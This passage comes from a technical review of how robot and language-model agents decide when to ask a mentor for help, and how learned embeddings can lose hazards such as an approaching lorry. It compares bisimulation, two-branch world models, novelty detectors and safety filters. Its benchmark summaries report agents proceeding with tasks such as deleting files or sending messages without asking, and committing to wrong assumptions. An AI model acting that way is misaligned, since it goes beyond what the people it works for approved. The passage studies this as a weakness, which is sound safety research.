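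*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an earlier guarantee for agents that ask an adviser to help them avoid traps, which are states with no way back. The guarantee assumes a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states, so it does not cover a lorry that appears in none of those environments. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues explain that the adviser must always act safely but needs to take the best action only sometimes.

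In these models, the mentor helps by choosing or recommending the agent's next action, which is what the robot needs when a trailer swings wide. Phoning the driver is a different kind of help because it changes what the lorry does. The guarantees don't measure the value of that call, so we can learn little from them about hazards that only the mentor can act on.

### Requests that come before or after the mistake

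In experiments on asking for help, agents have often asked late. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents to recognise and avoid irreversible states, such as an object that a robot arm has pushed off the table. An agent asks for help once it has entered such a state. Supervisors therefore do not have to watch training constantly, and someone can put the object back on the table. The same trigger would not prevent a collision with a lorry, because the agent would ask for help only after the collision.

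Trinh and colleagues tested five measures of the agent's uncertainty as triggers for requesting help in CoinRun. The requests mostly came too late, and the measures did not differ significantly in performance. All five did better than no help, but asking at random moments did better still. Trinh and colleagues suspect this was because many random requests came early in the level, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin. If so, a request made at a random moment can help more than a well-founded one that comes too late.

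*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. At each step, a coordination policy decided whether the novice or an expert would act. The triggers tested for calling the expert included the novice's uncertainty, an anomaly detector and random choice. Each step under the expert's control reduced the total reward by a fixed fraction of the average reward per step. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random was again among the strong methods.

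Danesh and colleagues also trained coordination policies directly on the test tasks, with access to the expert, to find out how well a policy could do. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that received the raw observation generally did better than those that received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The novices had learned from rewards rather than by predicting actions, so this isn't a direct test of inverse-dynamics embeddings, but it suggests that features good enough for acting are often not good enough for deciding when to ask.

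Language-model agents show a similar weakness. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. Models that solved 75% to 89% of the tasks with full information solved 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. They often committed to a wrong assumption before they noticed anything was missing.

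One HiL-Bench test separates judgement from access to information. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and run queries, but 11% when it had only the task description. Most gaps show up only when the agent looks at the data.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) examined whether models ask before they act, using 156 scenarios about tasks such as deleting files and sending messages. In pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in their stakes, higher stakes made some models much less likely to go ahead, by up to 65 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not react to the stakes (L in the asking rule), although it agreed with human judges more often than any other model. About half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way, so the exact effects are uncertain.

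All ten models asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A robot that correctly answers a written question about lorries might therefore still fail to call its mentor in the yard. The scenarios also cover permission for the agent's own actions, not hazards that approach while the agent is busy.

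### Warnings that nobody asked for

If an alarm fails to sound, a mentor who sees the lorry first can warn the robot without being asked, but an inverse-dynamics embedding may discard that warning too. When asking is one of the robot's actions, an answer is evidence that the robot asked. Action prediction therefore rewards the encoder for recording that an answer came, but not what the answer was, because "go left" and "go right" are equally good evidence of a request. A warning that depends only on the lorry is not evidence of any action by the robot, so action prediction does not reward recording it at all.

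If the warning is a lamp in the camera's view, the encoder may drop it along with the lorry, because the robot's actions affect neither. The robot would then miss both the danger and the warning. A direct line from the mentor's button to the robot's controls avoids this, because the signal does not pass through the encoder.

Ebtekar and Cohen expect a handover that the agent triggers itself to be more robust than a shutdown button. But the agent can trigger it only in response to what it observes, so an agent whose embedding omits the lorry has the greatest need for an outside warning. Outside warnings can also fail because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, a mentor who would never cause a disaster may still not recognise one in the making. They also require somebody to keep watching the yard, which the alarm was supposed to make unnecessary.

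## Ways to keep hazards visible, and their costs

If nobody else is watching the yard, the robot has to detect the lorry itself. Engineers can change the training so that the embedding keeps information about hazards, or they can add a separate detector that receives the whole picture. Changing the training mostly helps with hazards that appear in the training data. A separate detector can respond to hazards nobody has met before, but it also responds to harmless changes, such as a new advert.

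### Learning from past harm

Reward grounding also trains the encoder to predict rewards, so it has to keep whatever the rewards depend on. Pendharkar found this effective even with reward labels on 2% of transitions. But predicting only the immediate reward doesn't train the encoder to represent a lorry that will cause damage later.

Bisimulation handles the delay. It is a rule for merging states, under which two states may share an embedding only if they lead to the same rewards now and at every later step. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, start from a version that measures how far apart two states are under a given policy:

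d(s₁, s₂) = |r(s₁) − r(s₂)| + γ · W(s₁, s₂).

Here r is the expected reward at the current step, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and W is the distance between the next states. If the next states are random, W is the average distance between them when the possible outcomes are paired to make that average as small as possible.

Suppose the robot is waiting in the bay and a lorry will hit it in 20 steps unless it moves. If a collision costs 100 and γ is 0.95, the distance between this state and the empty yard is 100 × 0.95²⁰, or about 36. An encoder trained to reproduce such distances has to record the lorry well before the collision.

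This figure assumes a policy that stays in the lorry's path. If the recordings come from a careful driver who moves aside and loses only a parcel worth 1, the distance falls to 0.36, and the lorry looks like only a minor delay. The original definition avoids this by comparing states under every action, but the data must then include what happens when the robot stays put. Designers could get some of this information without collisions by recording a penalty for each near miss.

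Pendharkar tested whether an embedding trained by self-prediction separates states that bisimulation separates. A random patch in the image determined the reward, and the bisimulation distance between the patch's two values is 1, so the embedding should separate them. Relative to the spread of the embeddings, the gap between the two values was only 0.11 for self-prediction, compared with 2.00 for an encoder trained to reconstruct the image.

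The encoder learns only from recordings, so a hazard that has never lowered the reward in them does not affect the trained distances. With perfect knowledge of the world, bisimulation would separate a yard containing a dangerous new forklift from an empty one. The trained encoder may treat the forklift like a lorry because the two look alike, but nothing in the training ensures this.

Toso and colleagues removed the reward term because they wanted a world model that could plan for new tasks without reward labels. That leaves d = γW, which holds if the distance between all states is zero. To prevent the encoder from collapsing in this way, they add a loss that keeps the embeddings spread out. In this version, the bisimulation rule alone no longer ensures that the embedding keeps the lorry, which now depends on the rest of the training.

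Their encoder compresses the output of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of images, from 384 numbers per image patch to 32. In a maze task, a world model that used the DINOv2 features directly reached the goal in 80% of trials with the familiar background and 48% with a strong colour gradient behind the maze. The bisimulation model stayed at 78%. On the block-pushing task, with only 1,000 training samples, moving coloured dots reduced the direct model's success rate from 48% to 12% and the bisimulation model's from 36% to 30%.

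These are good results for ignoring distractors, but they don't show whether the embedding keeps hazards, because the dots in the maze could not collide with the agent or otherwise affect it. Toso and colleagues also prove that states at a small bisimulation distance have similar planning costs, but the cost in that theorem is the distance to the goal, which doesn't include collisions.

### Storing the uncontrollable part separately

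An encoder can also keep everything. Maximising forward information preserves predictable hazards along with predictable adverts. A world model with two branches also keeps both, but separates them from what the agent controls. *Iso-Dream* (2022) introduced one such design, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended it.

The first branch predicts the next controllable state s from the present one and the action. An inverse model is trained to recover the action from two successive states of this branch, which encourages the branch to hold what the action changes. The second branch predicts the next uncontrollable state z from the present one alone. Another network holds the static background. The model redraws the camera image by blending a picture from each of the three, using masks that set each picture's share of every pixel.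 Leaving out a lorry makes the redrawn image worse, so training pushes the model to record lorries even if they have never blocked the robot or reduced its reward.

Before choosing an action, the agent runs the second branch several steps ahead. It then combines the predictions with its present controllable state:

e = softmax(s Zᵀ) Z + s,

where Z lists the predicted uncontrollable states. The softmax turns the match between s and each prediction into a weight, and the policy chooses an action from the result, e. The planner of Byrd and colleagues, by contrast, ignores the uncontrollable features.

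Pan and colleagues tested the extended model on a simulated motorway with 30 other moving vehicles. The agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image from a roof camera and earned reward for progress, minus penalties for collisions and steering. After 500,000 steps its average return was about 60. DreamerV2, which mixes controllable and uncontrollable features in one state, reached about 10. Denoised MDP, which plans only with features that are both controllable and relevant, reached about 25.

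Removing either the inverse model or the look-ahead lowered performance. Looking 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead gave similar results, but not looking ahead at all was much worse. This is the best evidence so far that an agent benefits from an explicit record of vehicles it cannot control. However, the return combines progress with collisions, so it doesn't show how many collisions the look-ahead prevented.

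In the 2022 version, the first branch sometimes captured all the movement in the scene and left the second with almost nothing. The extension counters this by testing each branch with several hypothetical actions during training, rewarding the first for predicting different outcomes and penalising the second for doing so. It also adds a gate that lets the agent's state influence the second branch at certain moments, for example when another driver brakes because the agent has changed lanes. With the gate, the agent overtook when there was room, whereas before it tended to stay behind the car in front.

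The separation is harder when the camera moves with the agent, because every action shifts the whole image. In the driving tests, the first branch mainly captured the mountains and trees and the second mainly captured the other vehicles, though some of the vehicles' movement also appeared in the first.

The designers have to decide in advance whether the second branch matters. Pan and colleagues let the policy use it on the motorway, but switched it off in tests with video backgrounds and treated its contents as noise. The yard needs both settings at once, since the lorry and the advertising screen belong in the same branch. The policy could learn to attend to the lorry and ignore the screen, but only from rewards. *Iso-Dream* lists longer training and this dependence on prior knowledge as limitations.

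The second branch has not learned how to redraw a forklift that appears in no training image, or how it moves. Unfamiliar scenery also affected the controllable branch. When Pan and colleagues trained agents with 10 simple background videos and tested them with 100 complex ones, the score fell from 938 to 692 on a finger-spinning task and from 639 to 441 on a cheetah-running task. A novelty alarm that used both branches might respond to the forklift, but it would also respond to new adverts.

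### Obstacles several moves away

Action-bisimulation replaces the reward in bisimulation with a single-step inverse model. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, first train an ordinary encoder ψ to predict actions, with a penalty that keeps its embeddings small. They then train a second encoder to match the distance

d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − c) · ‖ψ(s₁) − ψ(s₂)‖ + c · E_a[W(s₁, s₂, a)],

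where E_a is the average over actions chosen uniformly at random, W is the distance between the states that follow action a, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future.

One of the test worlds is a grid in which the agent can move in four directions around obstacles. When an obstacle blocks a move, the inverse model needs information about which side the obstacle is on to infer which way the agent tried to go. The first encoder therefore records adjacent obstacles, and the recursive term extends this to obstacles further away. Suppose c is 0.9 and the first encoder's embeddings with and without a wall differ by 1 when the agent stands next to it. The wall then adds 0.1 to the distance through the first term. From one cell further away, only one of the four moves brings the agent next to the wall, so the wall adds 0.9 × ¼ × 0.1, or about 0.02, counting only the direct route. From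 three cells further away, it adds about 0.001.

A lorry that will block the robot in three steps has a larger effect than the wall, because every action leads to the same obstruction. Its contribution is 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.07. Responding this early is an advantage over a single-step embedding, which responds only when the obstacle is about to get in the way. The method still requires recordings in which lorries got in the way, and a forward model that can predict their movement.

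Rudolph and colleagues trained their encoders on random actions, then let agents fine-tune them with rewards in mazes and in scanned buildings. Action-bisimulation learned fastest, and moving video backgrounds barely slowed it but badly affected the other methods. The final scores were much closer, with action-bisimulation averaging −14.3 in the grid world against −12.6 for the single-step encoder, and 0.775 against 0.772 in the scanned buildings. An encoder trained by multi-step action prediction reached only −49.4 in the grid world. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that after several random moves, the agent's position no longer reveals much about its first action.

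Rudolph and colleagues also prove that an ideal version of their embedding contains no information about a feature that evolves independently of the agent and does not affect it. That is the right outcome for the advertising screen, but the embedding has the same gap as single-step action prediction. They say it will leave out a goal shown in the image, because the agent cannot control where the goal is, and they rely on fine-tuning with rewards to restore it. The embedding would also leave out a timed traffic light, or a lorry that never obstructed the robot during training.

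### A second detector for the whole picture

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, compute a novelty score without predicting the future or the agent's actions. They give a network f random weights and never train it. A second network, g, learns to reproduce the output of f on the pictures the agent has seen. The novelty score is the remaining error,

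‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

The error is small on familiar pictures because g has trained on similar ones, but g usually gets the output wrong on unfamiliar pictures. In a test with handwritten digits, g trained mostly on zeros, and its error on another digit fell as the training data included more examples of that digit.

A reversing lorry can raise this score even if it has no bearing on any action. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the score often jumped when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues add that agents trained with this bonus often keep interacting with danger instead of exploring further. This is a drawback for exploration, but it suggests that the score could be useful in an alarm.

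Burda and colleagues designed the method to avoid the noisy-television problem. Because g receives the picture itself instead of having to predict the next one, and f always gives the same output for a given picture, there is no randomness left to predict. A screen that cycles through three adverts soon becomes familiar.

Distractors become a problem again when the pictures keep changing, which is why this bonus failed in the Random Disco Maze. A new advert also counts as new under g, whether or not anything in the yard has changed, so the score can't distinguish the advert from a forklift.

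*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out another weakness. The score is a distance with no fixed scale, so it doesn't correspond to a number of earlier visits, and how fast it falls with repetition depends on the details of training. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold by trial on recorded pictures. Repetition also hides hazards. If lorries drove past harmlessly in a thousand training pictures, the next lorry gets a low score even when it is heading for the robot.

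A detector can instead use embeddings from a network pretrained on varied data, whose training did not favour keeping only what this robot controls. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a related nearest-neighbour detector that runs alongside a robot's policy and can raise an alarm when, for example, someone stands between the robot and a door handle. Setting its threshold requires labelled images of both normal and anomalous situations, so the method needs examples of what can go wrong. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) connects a similar alarm to a human expert, who describes how the strange scene corresponds to familiar ones so that the robot can reuse a known behaviour. This helps only if one of the robot's known behaviours suits the new danger.

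Whether a scene is unusual also depends on what the robot is doing. A lorry in the bay is ordinary while the robot is charging in its shed but alarming while the robot is crossing the bay. *RC-NF* (2026) gives its detector a code for the current task. Without the code, the detector could recognise only what was unusual relative to the whole training set, and its performance dropped to around 0.6.

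The second detector should be able to call the mentor by itself. If its score is multiplied by the filtered embedding's score, as the Never Give Up agent does with a capped factor, a low score from the embedding can suppress the alarm.

### How many alarms are real

Hazards are rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows a hazard, and a detector that checks one frame a second catches 99% of hazards and wrongly flags 1% of the other frames. Over 10,000 frames, or nearly three hours, it raises on average 0.99 true alarms and 100 false ones. The mentor gets a call about every 100 seconds, and only about one call in 100 is for a real hazard.

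Those calls can still be worth making. In the earlier example of the asking rule, harm was a loss of 1,000, the mentor prevented 90% of it, and each question was a loss of 5. If every hazard would cause harm without help, the probability of harm after an alarm is 0.0098, and asking prevents an expected loss of 8.8. If half the hazards would pass without harm, asking prevents an expected loss of only 4.4, which is less than the 5 lost by asking. The same is true if the mentor starts ignoring every second call after a long run of false alarms.

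Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real if detection stayed at 99%. This is hard to achieve by raising the alarm threshold. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores from ordinary recordings, so the 99th percentile gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A rate of 0.01% requires the 99.99th percentile, which engineers cannot estimate reliably without far more than 10,000 ordinary frames. The higher threshold also misses more hazards.

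Requiring two alarms in a row is a simpler solution, but it relies on false alarms being independent from frame to frame. If they were, a pair would occur by chance only once in 10,000 frames. But a new advert stays on the screen, so it triggers the alarm again in the next frame. Suppose such adverts appear in 5% of frames and always trigger the detector. The false-alarm rate then rises to about 6%, and only about one alarm in 600 is real, even though the detector passed its calibration on the old adverts.

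### Ignoring what cannot reach the robot

A detector would raise fewer false alarms if it ignored novelties that could not harm the robot. Action-bisimulation does something like this for fixed obstacles. When Rudolph and colleagues put the agent in a corridor that it could not leave, the embedding responded to changes inside the corridor but not to visible obstacles outside it. A fixed obstacle can harm the robot only if the robot can reach it, but a lorry may drive in from a part of the yard that the robot can never enter.

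The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* considers whether the robot can still avoid harm. It starts with a safety margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe embeddings and negative for failures, and computes a value that, leaving out discounting, is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted embedding after action a. V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as well as possible from now on. A negative V means that no sequence of actions avoids failure. The filter overrides the task policy before V reaches that point. With an embedding that included the lorry, V would show whether the robot still had time to move aside.

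To cover unknown dangers, the filter also counts a prediction as a failure if an ensemble of networks disagrees too strongly about it. Disagreement is the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If every network predicts that the screen's brightness could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, combining the predictions adds no uncertainty, so the flicker doesn't raise the disagreement score. The score doesn't depend on which brightness appears, so it avoids the swings that remain after subtracting expected noise from an actual prediction error.

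However, like any ensemble score computed from embeddings, this one cannot reflect a feature that the embedding has lost. A poster that confuses the networks counts as a failure, just as a forklift does. Learning ℓ also requires labelled failures. The calibration method limits false alarms on ordinary data, but because it uses no examples of unfamiliar data, it doesn't guarantee how many new hazards the filter will detect. In the leading example, a robot arm plays Jenga, and the tower falls because of the arm's own movements.

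Sinha and colleagues add a step that judges consequences. A fast detector uses a language model to embed the current observation, then compares the result with stored embeddings from normal operation. It runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. If the detector raises an alarm, a larger language model receives a text description of the scene and chooses between carrying on and one of several prepared responses, such as landing a drone in a different field. This second stage could ignore the poster and respond to the forklift without any labelled examples of forklifts.

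The larger model is slow, so until its answer arrives, the robot stays on paths from which it can still carry out every prepared response. These responses lead to places where the robot's own movements can keep it safe. A field is a safe landing place only while nothing else drives into it, so the yard robot would also need a forecast of the lorry's path. If the text description omits the lorry, the larger model cannot take it into account.

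None of these systems directly estimates whether an unfamiliar object could reach the robot in time to harm it. A crude estimate needs only distance and speed. If vehicles in the yard never exceed 3 metres a second and the robot needs 5 seconds to get clear, it can ignore any new object more than 15 metres away. A rangefinder could also show that the poster is flat against the wall. The distance rule needs no examples of forklifts, but it fails if something moves faster than expected or approaches from behind a corner. It also raises an alarm for every harmless pedestrian within 15 metres.

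### The remedies compared

The entries for new hazards are mostly inferences from how each method works, since the experiments tested distractors and known dangers.

| Remedy | Known hazards | New hazards | Distractors | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward grounding | Keeps those whose cost the reward prediction covers | Only by chance resemblance to known ones | Drops them | Some rewards |
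| Bisimulation with rewards | Also keeps those whose cost comes later | Only by chance resemblance | Drops them | Rewards |
| Bisimulation without rewards | No guarantee | No guarantee | Largely ignores them | None, but needs a pretrained encoder |
| Two-branch world model | Keeps them, if the policy uses the second branch | Uncertain | Keeps them in the same branch as hazards | Actions, rewards and a setting chosen by hand |
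| Action-bisimulation | Keeps those that have obstructed the agent | Only by chance resemblance | Drops them | Actions |
| Random network distillation on the whole picture | Misses those that have become familiar | Likely to respond | New ones cause false alarms | None |
| Nearest neighbours in pretrained features | Misses those that have become familiar | Likely to respond if the features register them | New ones can cause false alarms | Normal recordings, sometimes labelled anomalies |
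| Safety filter with ensemble disagreement | Detects those that the embedding holds | Responds if the embedding registers them and the networks disagree | Ignores familiar noise, but new ones can cause false alarms | Failures and actions |
| Fast detector followed by a language model | Can judge them if the fast detector responds | Can judge them if the description mentions them | Can dismiss them after a delay | Normal recordings |
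| Distance and speed rule | Covers those within range | Covers those within range | Ignores flat or distant ones | None, but needs a depth sensor and a speed limit |
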